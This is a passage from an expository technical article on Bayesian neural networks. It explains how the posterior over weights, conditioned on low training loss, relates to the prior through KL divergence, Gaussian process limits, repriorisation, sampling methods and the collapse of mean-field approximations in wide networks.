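# The Bayesian Posterior of Neural Network Weights Given Low Training Loss, and How Close It Stays to the Prior

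## Conditioning random weights on low training loss

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random, most often independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. Training changes them so that the network's outputs on a set of known examples come close to the right answers. The training loss measures how far off those outputs are. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so a vast number of weight settings fit the same data.

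Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights downhill on the loss in small steps and ends at one setting of the weights with low training loss. Which setting it reaches depends on details of the procedure. A Bayesian description leaves the procedure out. It starts from the prior, the distribution of the weights before any data, and reweights it by how well each setting fits the training examples to give the posterior. How much the posterior resembles the prior depends on what one compares. A single weight can be almost indistinguishable from an untrained one even when the network's predictions have changed completely.

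### Prior and volume

Let θ be the list of all d weights and p(θ) the prior density. The usual Gaussian prior has mean zero and variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs a neuron receives, which keeps signals at a steady size as layers grow wider. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) describe an equivalent parameterization in which every weight is standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scale factor appears in the network's formula. Both parameterizations give the same distribution over functions. With standard-normal weights, a shift of 0.02 in a weight is 0.02 prior standard deviations.

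"Volume" in this field nearly always means prior probability. Geometric volume works poorly because some directions in weight space have no effect on the network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the example of image pixels that are blank in every picture of a data set. The weights attached to these pixels can take any value, so the region of equivalent networks is infinitely large. Under a Gaussian prior, the same region has a volume between 0 and 1.

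### Hard and soft conditioning

Hard conditioning sets a threshold ε on the training loss L(θ) and keeps exactly the weight settings at or below it:

p(θ | fit) = p(θ) / Z if L(θ) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The constant Z is the evidence, the total prior probability of fitting the data. For classification with zero training error, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes it as the probability that randomly sampled parameters produce the correct training labels.

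A threshold on the loss and a threshold on the number of mistakes can select different weights. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number rescales the output without changing which class wins. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU classifier that already labels every training example correctly can therefore push its cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classification) towards zero, as Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. A low cross-entropy threshold thus favours large weights, while rescaling a layer doesn't affect whether the network meets a threshold on mistakes.

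Soft conditioning has no cut-off. It multiplies the prior by a factor that falls smoothly with the loss:

p(θ | data) = p(θ) exp(−β L(θ)) / Z,

where Z is now the prior average of exp(−β L(θ)), and 1/β is the temperature. At β = 0 the data count for nothing and the posterior equals the prior. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as many network losses are, β = 1 gives Bayes' rule in its textbook form. For a model that assumes Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the targets, that loss is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². Hard conditioning fits the same formula, with a loss of zero below the threshold and infinity above it. The practical difference lies among settings that all fit well: hard conditioning treats them alike, whereas soft conditioning still prefers the one with the lower loss.

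### Guess and Check

Drawing weights from the prior until a draw fits the training set gives an exact sample from the hard-conditioned posterior. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues) used this procedure as a "guess-and-check" optimiser, and it is still called Guess and Check. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) treats it as rejection sampling from the posterior. If Z is the probability that a prior draw fits, the probability that the first t − 1 draws fail and draw t both fits and lies in some region A is (1 − Z)^(t−1) × P(A and fit). Summing over all t gives P(A and fit)/Z, which is the posterior probability of A.

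The procedure needs 1/Z draws on average for each one it accepts, so the share of accepted draws also estimates Z. Peleg and Hein compare that share with the probability that random guessing between two classes gets all n training labels right, which is 1/2ⁿ. That is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. It is also exactly the average prior probability of a labelling, since the probabilities of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of a training set sum to 1. Random networks produce some labellings more often than others. They tend to give every input the same class, so on a very small balanced set they can do worse than random guessing. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with n, which limited Peleg and Hein to two-class problems with few examples.

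Rejection sampling also works for soft conditioning if the sampler accepts each draw from the prior with probability exp(−β L(θ)). Hron and colleagues did this in 2020 for a network with three hidden layers and a small regression data set, making two million proposals at each of four widths. They accepted 3,187 draws at width 1, 6,796 at width 10, 8,348 at width 100 and 8,596 at width 1,000, so extra weights did not make fitting harder in this experiment. The acceptance rate estimates the evidence, which differs by less than a factor of three between the narrowest network, with only a handful of weights, and the widest, with about two million. Between the two largest widths it differs by only about 3%.

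### The volume ratio and the cost of fitting

Let A be any set of weight settings: those with a large first weight, say, or those that misclassify more than a tenth of new inputs. Integrating the hard-conditioned density over A gives

P(A | fit) = P(A and fit) / Z.

The posterior probability of a property is the prior volume of weights that fit the training data and have the property, divided by the prior volume of all weights that fit the data. The volume hypothesis is that weights that generalise well make up most of the latter volume.

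Conditioning on low training loss does not change the relative probabilities of weights that fit the data. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) gives this result for functions. A function f that reproduces all the training labels has posterior probability P(f)/Z, so if one fitting function was a thousand times likelier than another before the data, it still is afterwards. Conditioning can also multiply the probability of a property A by at most 1/Z. The part of A that fits the data cannot have more prior probability than A itself, so P(A | fit) ≤ P(A)/Z, and any property with a prior probability far below Z stays rare.

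The overall distance between posterior and prior is just as easy to compute. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution Q to a distribution P is the average, over draws from Q, of log(Q/P). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Under hard conditioning the ratio of posterior to prior density is 1/Z at every setting the posterior can produce, so the average is trivial:

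KL(posterior to prior) = −log Z.

Buzaglo and colleagues use this identity for networks with zero training error. The divergence from posterior to prior is then the negative logarithm of Z, the prior probability of drawing weights that fit the training data. If that probability is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, whatever the shape of the fitting region and however many weights the network has. The divergence from prior to posterior is infinite whenever Z is below 1, because the prior gives positive probability to a set of weights that has zero probability under the posterior.

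Among all distributions that produce only fitting weights, the hard-conditioned posterior has the smallest divergence to the prior. The divergence of any such distribution Q to the prior equals −log Z plus its divergence to the posterior, and the second term cannot be negative. A training algorithm that reaches zero error therefore cannot produce a distribution closer to the prior than this posterior.

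Under soft conditioning the evidence pays for two things:

−log Z = average posterior value of β L + KL(posterior to prior).

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) derives the matching result that the softly conditioned posterior minimises average loss plus 1/β times the KL divergence from the prior. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) proves that a penalty for leaving the prior must be the KL divergence if it does not depend on the loss and if, for every loss, adding it to β times the average loss gives an upper bound on −log Z, with equality at the posterior.

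The same quantity controls a guarantee about new data. For two-class problems that the network can fit perfectly, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) proves that, with high probability, a draw from the posterior trained on m examples has a test error that satisfies

−ln(1 − error) < [ln(1/Z) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1),

where δ and γ are the permitted chances of an unlucky training set and an unlucky draw. For large m the first term dominates. If fitting costs 0.1 nats per example, the bound on the error is a little under 10 per cent. If it costs ln 2 = 0.69 nats per example, the coin-flip rate, the bound is 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. *Position* (2025) notes that once training error is zero the bound depends only on the evidence and the number of examples, and is indifferent to the path by which the weights were trained. It remains a statement about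 posterior draws, and it transfers to gradient descent only as far as gradient descent behaves like one.

### Four senses of "close to the prior"

Researchers compare posterior and prior in four ways, and for one and the same network the answers can point in opposite directions.

Averaging the posterior over all other weights gives the marginal distribution of one weight, or of a fixed small set of weights. Hron and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a fixed training set, these marginals approach the prior in very wide networks. The tendency of single weights to keep their prior distribution in overparameterised networks is called prior conformity.

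The **joint distribution** covers all d weights at once, including the correlations between them. The identity KL = −log Z applies to the divergence between the joint posterior and the joint prior, and it also limits the marginals. When the prior treats the weights as independent, the joint divergence equals the sum of the d single-weight divergences plus a nonnegative term for correlations. The average divergence per weight is therefore at most −log Z divided by d. For a network with a million weights and a −log Z of 100 nats, that average is at most 0.0001 nats. The limit applies only to the average, so the distributions of a few weights may still move far from their priors.

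The joint posterior over the weights can also be compared with the prior after transforming the posterior weights with a map that depends on the training data. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022) call such a map "repriorisation" in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*. Applying the same invertible map to both distributions would leave the KL divergence between them unchanged. Because this map is applied only to the posterior, the divergence can fall to zero while the original weights remain as far from the prior as before, with the information about the data now contained in the map. Some map of this kind exists for almost any smooth posterior, so a small divergence after the transformation is informative only when the map is simple and explicit.

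The posterior and prior can be compared over the functions the networks compute instead of over their weights. For complete functions, the divergence equals the joint divergence of the weights, because conditioning reweights each weight setting by a factor that depends only on the function it computes. For predictions on a few chosen inputs, the divergence can be smaller, and it is zero for inputs about which the training data give no information.

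### Why random weights lie on a shell

Prior and posterior draws can easily have similar lengths, so this resemblance means little. The probability density of d standard-normal weights is highest at the origin, where all of them are zero, but when d is large, draws almost never land near it. The amount of space at distance r from the origin grows like r^(d−1), while the density falls like exp(−r²/2), so their product peaks at r = √(d − 1). Near the peak, the product's logarithm curves like that of a Gaussian with variance 1/2, so the spread in length is about 0.71 however large d is. For d = 10, *SunBURST* (2026) gives a radius of 3.0 and a spread of 0.71, or 24 per cent of the radius. At d = 10,000, the radius is 100 and the spread is 0.7 per cent of it. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) calls this thin shell a "soap bubble".

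Conditioning on the training data rarely moves the weights off this shell, because the posterior probability of any event A is at most P(A)/Z. Under the prior, the chance that the length differs from its average by more than t is at most 2 exp(−t²/2). Under the posterior, that chance is at most 1/Z times as large, so the length almost certainly stays within √(2 log(1/Z)) plus a few units of its prior average. If log(1/Z) is 100 nats, the square root is about 14. In a network with a million weights, the shell has radius 1,000, so the posterior stays within a couple of per cent of it.

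Weight vectors on the same shell have the same length but can point in different directions, and the direction determines nearly everything about the function. If a two-class network ends in a linear layer, flipping the sign of every weight in that layer (and of its bias, if it has one) reverses every prediction without changing the length. A classifier with no errors and one that is wrong on every input therefore lie on the same shell, with equal prior density. So if a trained network's weights have the same overall size as at initialisation, that doesn't show how much the network has learned. The length can also change while the function stays the same. Zhang and colleagues recall that this happens when the weights into a ReLU layer are doubled and the weights out of it are halved.

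### One training example, worked in full

We can compute all four comparisons for a linear model, whose prediction for an input x is the weighted sum x·θ. Hron and colleagues illustrate their 2022 paper with two weights, a single training example with target y = 2, and noise variance 0.1. To see what happens as the model grows, we can keep the same target and noise but use d weights and an input of length 1 whose entries all equal 1/√d.

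The example constrains a single combination of weights, the prediction u = (θ₁ + … + θ_d)/√d. Under the prior, u is standard normal. Bayes' rule for Gaussians adds precisions, which are inverse variances. The prior contributes 1 and the example contributes 1/0.1 = 10, so the posterior variance of u is 1/11 ≈ 0.09. Its posterior mean is (2 × 10)/11 ≈ 1.82, a little below the target of 2 because the prior pulls it towards zero. In the d − 1 directions perpendicular to x, the posterior equals the prior exactly.

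The shift of 1.82 along x divides evenly among the weights, so each weight's mean moves by 1.82/√d and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.91/d. At d = 10,000 the mean is 0.018 and the variance 0.9999. Nobody could detect the change by looking at one weight. The total divergence, meanwhile, does not depend on d at all, since only one direction differs from the prior. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance v against a standard normal, the two divergences are

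KL(posterior to prior) = ½ (v + m² − 1 − ln v) = 2.4 nats,

KL(prior to posterior) = ½ ((1 + m²)/v − 1 + ln v) = 22 nats.

| Number of weights d | Shift in each weight's mean | KL of one weight, posterior to prior | KL of all weights, posterior to prior | KL of all weights, prior to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 2.4 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.00017 | 2.4 | 22 |
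| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0000017 | 2.4 | 22 |

The single-weight divergences add up to only about 1.65 nats for large d. The remaining 0.74 nats come from correlations between the weights. Every pair has a posterior covariance of −0.91/d, which is far too weak to notice in any one pair. Drawing each weight independently from its exact posterior marginal would keep the mean prediction at 1.82, because the 10,000 tiny shifts would still add up, but it would raise the variance of the prediction from 0.09 to almost 1. Drawing the weights from the prior instead would also return the mean prediction to zero, even though the prior matches each marginal to three decimal places in variance and to 0.018 in mean.

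The figures 2.4 and 22 differ because they compare the prior and posterior in opposite orders. Posterior draws are plausible under the prior, since a value of u near 1.82 is less than two prior standard deviations from zero. But typical prior draws are very improbable under the posterior, where u = 0 lies six standard deviations from the mean. Less noise widens the gap, and with a noise variance of 0.001 the two figures become about 5 and 2,500 nats. Hron and colleagues measure from prior to posterior, and their general formula for wide networks also gives 22 nats for this example, so their figures are not comparable with values of −log Z.

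The evidence, which can be checked by hand, is the prior average of exp(−(2 − u)²/0.2). It equals 0.049, so a rejection sampler accepts about one draw in twenty. By the identity for soft conditioning, −ln 0.049 = 3.02 nats is the sum of the average remaining loss, 0.62, and the divergence from the prior, 2.40. A hard version that keeps only draws with u between 1.7 and 2.3 has Z = 0.034 and a divergence from the prior of 3.4 nats, again for any d.

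At d = 10,000, conditioning on low training loss raises the average squared length of the weight vector from 10,000 to 10,002.4. This change is too small to detect from a single draw, because the squared length has a standard deviation of about 141.

A change of coordinates turns the posterior exactly into the prior. Subtracting 1.82 from the component of θ along x, dividing the result by 0.30 (the square root of 0.09), and leaving the other components unchanged gives a standard normal vector. Inverting this map requires x and y, so the map now contains the information from the training example. How much the predictions change depends on the input. On the training input, their mean goes from 0 to 1.82 and their variance from 1 to 0.09. For a new input of length 1 whose dot product with x is c, the mean is 1.82c and the variance is 1 − 0.91c², so training does not change the distribution of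 predictions for an input perpendicular to x.

The marginals depend on how evenly the input is spread across its entries. If x had been 1 in its first entry and 0 elsewhere, the first weight's mean would have shifted by the full 1.82 and the other weights' means would not have changed, but the KL divergence of the joint posterior from the prior would still have been 2.4 nats.

With n training examples whose inputs point in n independent directions, the data constrain n directions of weight space and leave the prior unchanged in the remaining d − n. If the inputs are perpendicular and each has length 1 and a target of size 2, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 2.4n nats. The typical shift of a weight is then 1.82 × √(n/d), which is 0.18 for 100 examples and 10,000 weights. It reaches 1.82 when there are as many examples as weights, and at that point the marginals no longer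 resemble the prior either. Nearly identical inputs constrain fewer directions, and they add less to the divergence if their targets agree. In a deep network with a linear last layer and Gaussian noise, the last layer is a linear model of this kind, with the activities of the final hidden layer as its inputs. Hron and colleagues use this fact in their construction. For the last layer's weights, n should be compared with the width of the final hidden layer. The earlier weights determine the activities, and therefore which directions the examples constrain.

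## Very wide networks with a fixed training set

In the linear model with one training example, adding weights shrank the change in each weight but left the total divergence from the prior at 2.4 nats. Deep networks behave similarly when their layers become very wide and the training set stays fixed. A very wide random network is close to a Gaussian process, for which Bayesian regression has an exact solution.

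### The Gaussian process limit

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. In 1996, Radford Neal connected Gaussian processes to neural networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a sum over its m hidden units, each multiplied by a random output weight with variance proportional to 1/m. Under the prior the units are independent and identically distributed, so by the central limit theorem the sum approaches a Gaussian process as m grows. This process has mean zero, so its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, fully determines it.

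Deeper networks need more care, because the units of a later layer all receive the same random signals and are not independent at finite width. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derived the limit for deep networks and used it for regression, and Matthews, Rowland and Hron (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence under broad conditions. The kernel follows from a recursion, which Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, write as

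K₁(x, x′) = C_b + C_W (x·x′)/n₀,

K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = C_b + C_W × average of φ(u)φ(u′).

Here n₀ is the number of input entries, φ is the activation function (the nonlinearity each unit applies), and C_b and C_W set the prior variances of biases and weights. The average is over a Gaussian pair (u, u′) whose variances and covariance come from K_ℓ. For ReLU units without biases, two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0 before the first hidden layer, 0.32 after it and 0.49 after the second.

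For a fixed list of inputs, Celli and Peccati prove that the distance between the random network and its Gaussian limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/width, and that this rate is the best possible. The error also depends on the number of inputs. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of width m and polynomial activations, and gives a bound of order √(n/m) on the total error over n inputs. This bound is informative only if the width grows at least as fast as the number of inputs.

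### The posterior over functions

Let K now also stand for the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, y for the list of targets, and k(x) for the kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. If the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior of the Gaussian process at x is Gaussian with

mean = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

variance = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

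With one example, a kernel value of 1, a target of 2 and σ² = 0.1, these formulas give a posterior mean of 1.82 and a variance of 0.09, the same as in the linear model. The two models' predictions differ at other inputs. In the linear model, training had no effect on the prediction at an input perpendicular to the training input. In a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the outputs at these two inputs have a prior correlation of 0.32, so training moves the mean prediction at the perpendicular input to 0.58.

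These formulas describe the posterior of the limiting process. It does not follow automatically that the posterior of a wide but finite network is close to it, since conditioning on an unlikely event can magnify small differences between two priors. Hron and colleagues supplied the missing proof in 2020, and it is short. Take any bounded, continuous quantity h that depends on the network's outputs. Its posterior average is

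(prior average of h × likelihood) / (prior average of the likelihood).

If the likelihood is a bounded, continuous function of the outputs on the training inputs, the numerator and denominator of this fraction are both prior averages of bounded, continuous quantities. Convergence of the prior to the Gaussian process means that such averages converge, so the fraction converges too, provided the denominator, the evidence Z, does not tend to zero. The Gaussian noise likelihood and the usual softmax likelihood for classification are both bounded and continuous. Celli and Peccati later showed that the posterior over outputs at any finite list of inputs also approaches its limit at a rate of 1/width.

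The theorem as stated does not cover hard conditioning, because a cut-off at a loss threshold is not continuous. The argument still works if, under the Gaussian process, the training loss has zero probability of exactly equaling the threshold. This is always true for squared error with an invertible kernel matrix.

Hron and colleagues tested the theorem with the exact posterior draws from the rejection-sampling experiment described earlier, at widths from 1 to 1,000. The networks used the error function as their activation, and the noise variance was 0.01. They compared the posterior mean and covariance at 100 evenly spaced test points with those of the Gaussian process. The gap shrank as the width grew, until the two were indistinguishable. Both differed clearly from the prediction for infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, which uses the neural tangent kernel instead. So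 even at infinite width, ordinary gradient descent does not draw exactly from the posterior.

### Single weights return to the prior

The same 2020 paper contains a result about weights that seems to contradict all this. As the layers grow and the training set stays the same, the posterior distribution of any finite set of weights that excludes the output bias converges to its prior. Yet the network's predictions fit the data, and the weights fully determine those predictions.

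The proof starts by fixing the chosen weights at some values and averaging the likelihood over prior draws of all the others. By Bayes' rule, this average divided by Z is the ratio of posterior to prior density at those values. Each unit's contribution is scaled by 1/√width, so the effect of a handful of fixed weights on the outputs vanishes as the layer's width grows. The average likelihood therefore tends to Z whatever the fixed values are, and the ratio tends to 1. The output bias is an exception because the network adds it to the output without this factor.

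Hron and colleagues stress that this result is narrow. It applies only to weights chosen before the width grows, so it doesn't cover a whole layer, or even a fixed percentage of one. It also doesn't specify how wide the network must be for the approximation to be good.

The choice of units can make the convergence look stronger than it is. If the weights have prior variance 1/width, the posterior and prior both shrink towards zero, which is enough to bring them closer together. Hron and colleagues show this with linear regression and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In the one-example model, if the weights are standard normal, this distance is 1.95 for any number of weights. If each weight has variance 1/d, the distance is 0.0195 at d = 10,000, although the networks are the same. The KL divergence does not depend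 on the units.

### The divergence of all the weights together

The apparent paradox disappears once one looks at all the weights jointly. In 2022, Hron and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the prior to the full weight posterior tends to a constant as the narrowest hidden layer grows:

KL(prior to posterior) → ½ [ Tr(K)/σ² + yᵀ(I/σ² − (K + σ²I)⁻¹)y − ln det((K + σ²I)/σ²) ].

Tr(K) is the sum of the kernel's diagonal entries. The constant equals the divergence between the prior and posterior of the Gaussian process, so in the limit the posterior over weights diverges from its prior by the same amount as the posterior over functions does.

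With one training example, K = 1, y = 2 and σ² = 0.1, the three terms are 10, 36.4 and −2.4. Half their sum is 22 nats, the value for the linear model. A quicker calculation uses the fact that the posterior density is the prior density times exp(−loss)/Z, so the divergence from prior to posterior equals the average loss of prior draws plus ln Z. The average squared error under the prior is 2² + 1 = 5, which gives an average loss of 5/0.2 = 25 nats. Adding ln Z = −3.02 again gives about 22 nats.

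The divergence in the opposite order, from posterior to prior, also converges. It equals −ln Z minus the average loss of posterior draws. Both terms converge by the 2020 argument, because loss × exp(−loss) is a bounded, continuous function of the outputs. For the single example, the limit is 2.4 nats.

Convergence of every small group of weights to the prior is therefore compatible with a joint divergence that never shrinks.

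### Repriorisation step by step

The proof also locates the divergence. It uses the repriorisation map of Hron and colleagues, which changes the last layer only.

Suppose we know the weights of all the earlier layers. Then we know the activities of the last hidden layer on the training inputs. Call them Ψ, a table with one row per example and one column per unit, scaled by 1/√width. The output is a linear function of the last layer's weights v, so their posterior given the earlier weights is the Gaussian of Bayesian linear regression, with

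covariance Σ = (I + ΨᵀΨ/σ²)⁻¹ and mean μ = ΣΨᵀy/σ².

Repriorisation replaces v with Σ^(−1/2)(v − μ) and leaves the earlier weights unchanged. Whatever the earlier weights are, the new last-layer coordinates are exactly standard normal at any width.

It remains to find the posterior of the earlier layers. Averaging the likelihood over v multiplies their prior density by

det(K̂ + σ²I)^(−1/2) × exp(−½ yᵀ(K̂ + σ²I)⁻¹y), where K̂ = ΨΨᵀ.

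K̂ is the kernel produced by a given draw of the earlier weights, and the data affect the posterior over those weights only through K̂. K̂ is an average over the units of the last hidden layer, so as the layers widen it converges to a fixed kernel K that is the same for practically every draw from the prior. In the limit, the factor above therefore takes the same value for practically every draw, and normalisation cancels it. The joint posterior of all the earlier weights converges to their prior, which is a much stronger result than the statement about finite sets. Since the new last-layer coordinates are standard normal, the KL divergence from the prior to the transformed posterior tends to zero.

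In the one-example model, for a network with a single hidden layer of M linear units and an input for which K = 1, K̂ varies from draw to draw with variance 2/M. A short expansion then gives a first-layer divergence of about 1.4/M nats. With 100 hidden units, that is roughly 0.015 nats out of a total near 22, and the rest is the divergence of the last layer given the first.

Conditioning a very wide network on a fixed training set thus leaves its hidden layers, and the kernel of similarities they compute between pairs of inputs, as they were at initialisation. This depends on the training set staying small. If the number of examples grows with the width, small changes in the kernel can greatly increase the likelihood.

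The map can also be run backwards to generate approximate posterior samples. This procedure draws all the weights from the prior, computes μ and Σ from the earlier layers, and replaces the last layer's draw z with μ + Σ^(1/2)z. Hron and colleagues did this for networks with three hidden layers and three data points, and the resulting functions approached the Gaussian process posterior as the width rose from 16 to 128. They describe the map as an extension of an older result for noiseless data, in which training only the last layer of a randomly initialised network on squared error gives an exact draw from that layer's posterior, given the other layers.

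The theorem assumes a Gaussian prior, a linear last layer and Gaussian noise with positive variance. It also requires K̂ to converge to K under the prior, which holds for fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. The constant 22 requires the noise condition because the divergence from prior to posterior grows without limit as σ² goes to zero. It also matters that the last layer is the one transformed. In a linear network with one hidden layer, one input and one output, the two layers play symmetrical roles and one could transform the first instead, but Hron and colleagues show that transforming the first layer fails for sigmoid units.

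### Sampling in the new coordinates

Rejection sampling is practical only for tiny data sets, so researchers usually explore the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a long chain of samples through small random moves. Successive samples resemble each other, so researchers use the effective sample size to estimate how many independent samples would be as informative as the chain.

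In the original coordinates, the data make the posterior very narrow in some directions and leave it wide in others. For linear models, Hron and colleagues calculate that the largest usable step shrinks in proportion to σ/√n. After repriorisation, a linear model's posterior is equally wide in every direction, and the largest usable step no longer depends on n or σ.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, treating the class labels as numerical targets. They sampled with Langevin Monte Carlo, which combines random moves with steps along the gradient of the posterior. For a fully connected network with three hidden layers and 256 training images, the advantage grew with width and reached a factor of 50 in effective sample size at 1,024 units per layer. At the same width, with subsets of 1,024 to 40,960 images, the gain was about tenfold. The advantage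 persisted even with forty times as many examples as units in a layer, where the theorem does not guarantee it.

Repriorisation helped less in a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) with 128 to 512 channels per layer. It improved sampling at least tenfold with 1,024 images but gave no improvement with 10,240. Hron and colleagues conclude that, for this architecture, a tenfold gain requires the last layer's width to be about equal to or greater than the number of training examples. They add that both chains may still have been too far from equilibrium after three million steps for a fair comparison.

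Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, used a sampler better suited to the new coordinates. A standard random-walk sampler proposes a move from the current point z to z + βw, where w is fresh standard normal noise, and then accepts or rejects it. In high dimensions, this proposal leaves the thin shell where Gaussian draws lie. With a million weights and β = 0.1, the vector's length grows from 1,000 to about 1,005, an increase of seven standard deviations. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson sampler instead proposes √(1 − β²)z + βw. If z is standard normal, so is this proposal, and rejections occur only to the extent that the transformed posterior differs from the prior. Since that difference vanishes as width grows, Pezzetti and colleagues proved that the acceptance rate tends to 1 for any fixed β. They proved the same for a version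 that also uses gradients.

Pezzetti and colleagues tested only networks with one hidden layer, using 256 CIFAR-10 images and widths from 512 to 8,192. The new sampler's acceptance rate rose steadily with width, while that of Langevin Monte Carlo generally fell. Effective sample sizes followed the same pattern at β = 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 0.01, the new sampler accepted most proposals but moved so little each time that its samples were nearly identical. The version without gradients also did poorly in narrower networks.

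### Why the factorised approximation ignores the data

The factorised approximation treats the weights as independent, which may cause errors even though each weight's own distribution returns to the prior. It gives each weight its own Gaussian and chooses the means and variances that minimise the average loss plus the KL divergence to the prior. Without the requirement of independence, the minimum would be the exact posterior.

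Requiring the approximate posterior to factorise works badly in wide networks. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) consider networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function, meaning one with φ(−z) = −φ(z), such as tanh. They prove that, for any fixed data set, the predictions of the best factorised approximation converge to those of the prior as the width grows, so the fit to the data is lost. The KL divergence between the approximation and the prior also tends to zero, which means that the approximation's joint distribution over the weights approaches the prior.

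A network with one hidden layer of M units, no biases and the single input x = 1 shows the mechanism. Its output is the sum of aᵢφ(wᵢ) over the units, divided by √M, where wᵢ is the weight into unit i and aᵢ the weight out of it. If the weights are independent, the mean of each product is the mean of aᵢ times the mean of φ(wᵢ). Both are zero under the prior, so the approximation has to shift the incoming and the outgoing weights to produce any mean prediction at all. Coker and colleagues bound the effect of such shifts. For an activation with slope at most 1, their argument gives in this simple case

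|mean prediction| ≤ KL / √M.

At M = 10,000, a mean prediction of 1.82 would therefore require a divergence from the prior of at least 182 nats. For a target of 2 and noise variance 0.1, a perfect fit lowers the loss by at most 25 nats compared with the prior. The approximation's divergence from the prior therefore cannot exceed 25 nats, which keeps its mean prediction below 0.25. With a million units, the limit on the mean prediction is 0.025.

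The exact posterior can correlate the two layers, so it gets the same prediction with a KL divergence from the prior that stays fixed as the width grows. If K = 1, the outgoing weight has a mean of about 1.82 φ(wᵢ)/√M given the incoming weight. This slight shift has the same sign as the unit's activity, so on average every unit moves the prediction in the right direction. The shifts contribute about 1.65 nats in total at any large width. Averaged over the incoming weight, however, the mean of the outgoing weight is exactly zero, because reversing the signs of both weights leaves the function unchanged. The correlation therefore does not appear in the marginals of the individual weights, and a product of those marginals loses it.

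*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) likewise traces the collapse to invariances, which are weight changes that do not affect the likelihood. The problem disappears if the first layer is fixed at random values. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that such a model can add hidden units without incurring a penalty for changes to their incoming weights. The sign of each unit's activity is then known, and independent shifts of the outgoing weights are enough to fit the mean, as they were in the linear model.

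ReLU is not odd, and its average activity under the prior is above zero, so shifting each outgoing weight by 1/√M changes the mean prediction by an amount that does not shrink with width. The shifts add only half a nat in total to the KL divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues used this construction to build a data set on which the predictions of a ReLU network's factorised approximation do not converge to the prior's as width grows. But on several synthetic and real data sets, they found that wider ReLU networks fitted the data increasingly badly under this approximation, whether or not their predictions approached the prior.

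With tanh-like activations, the collapse occurs at ordinary widths. On two data points with targets −1 and +1, the mean prediction of the factorised approximation was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width passed 1,000. The theoretical bounds are much looser. For L hidden layers, N examples and width M, they guarantee the collapse only if N^(L+1)/M tends to zero, so they require far greater width when there is more data or more depth.

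Other work finds milder versions of the same failure. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), factorised networks of width 16 and width 512 both fit the data reasonably well on average, but the wider one has much broader uncertainty intervals. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) shows that in wide two-layer networks the data and the prior balance only if the KL term is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to neurons. Reducing the weight of that term amounts to raising β, so the method approximates a colder posterior than the Bayesian one. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares the factorised approximation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampler that keeps the correlations between weights. On noisy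 data from a one-dimensional curve, the sampler predicted more accurately at every combination of width and activation function.

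## One hidden layer with width comparable to the training set

The hidden layers of very wide networks stay at the prior because the training set is small relative to the width. Doubling the kernel of a layer with M units lowers the log prior probability by an amount proportional to M, while the gain in log-likelihood typically grows with the number of training examples n. If n is fixed and M is large, the decrease exceeds the gain. In the proportional limit, n and M grow together at a fixed ratio α = n/M, so the two remain comparable. α = 0 corresponds to a fixed training set and an infinitely wide layer. At α = 1 there are as many examples as hidden units, but the network is still heavily overparameterised because each hidden unit has one weight for every input entry.

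The shell argument for the length of the weight vector also weakens here. Under the prior, the vector of the hidden layer's M outgoing weights lies near a shell of radius √M, and conditioning can change its length by roughly √(2 log(1/Z)). When log(1/Z) grows in proportion to M, this change is a fixed fraction of the radius.

### One number that depends on the data

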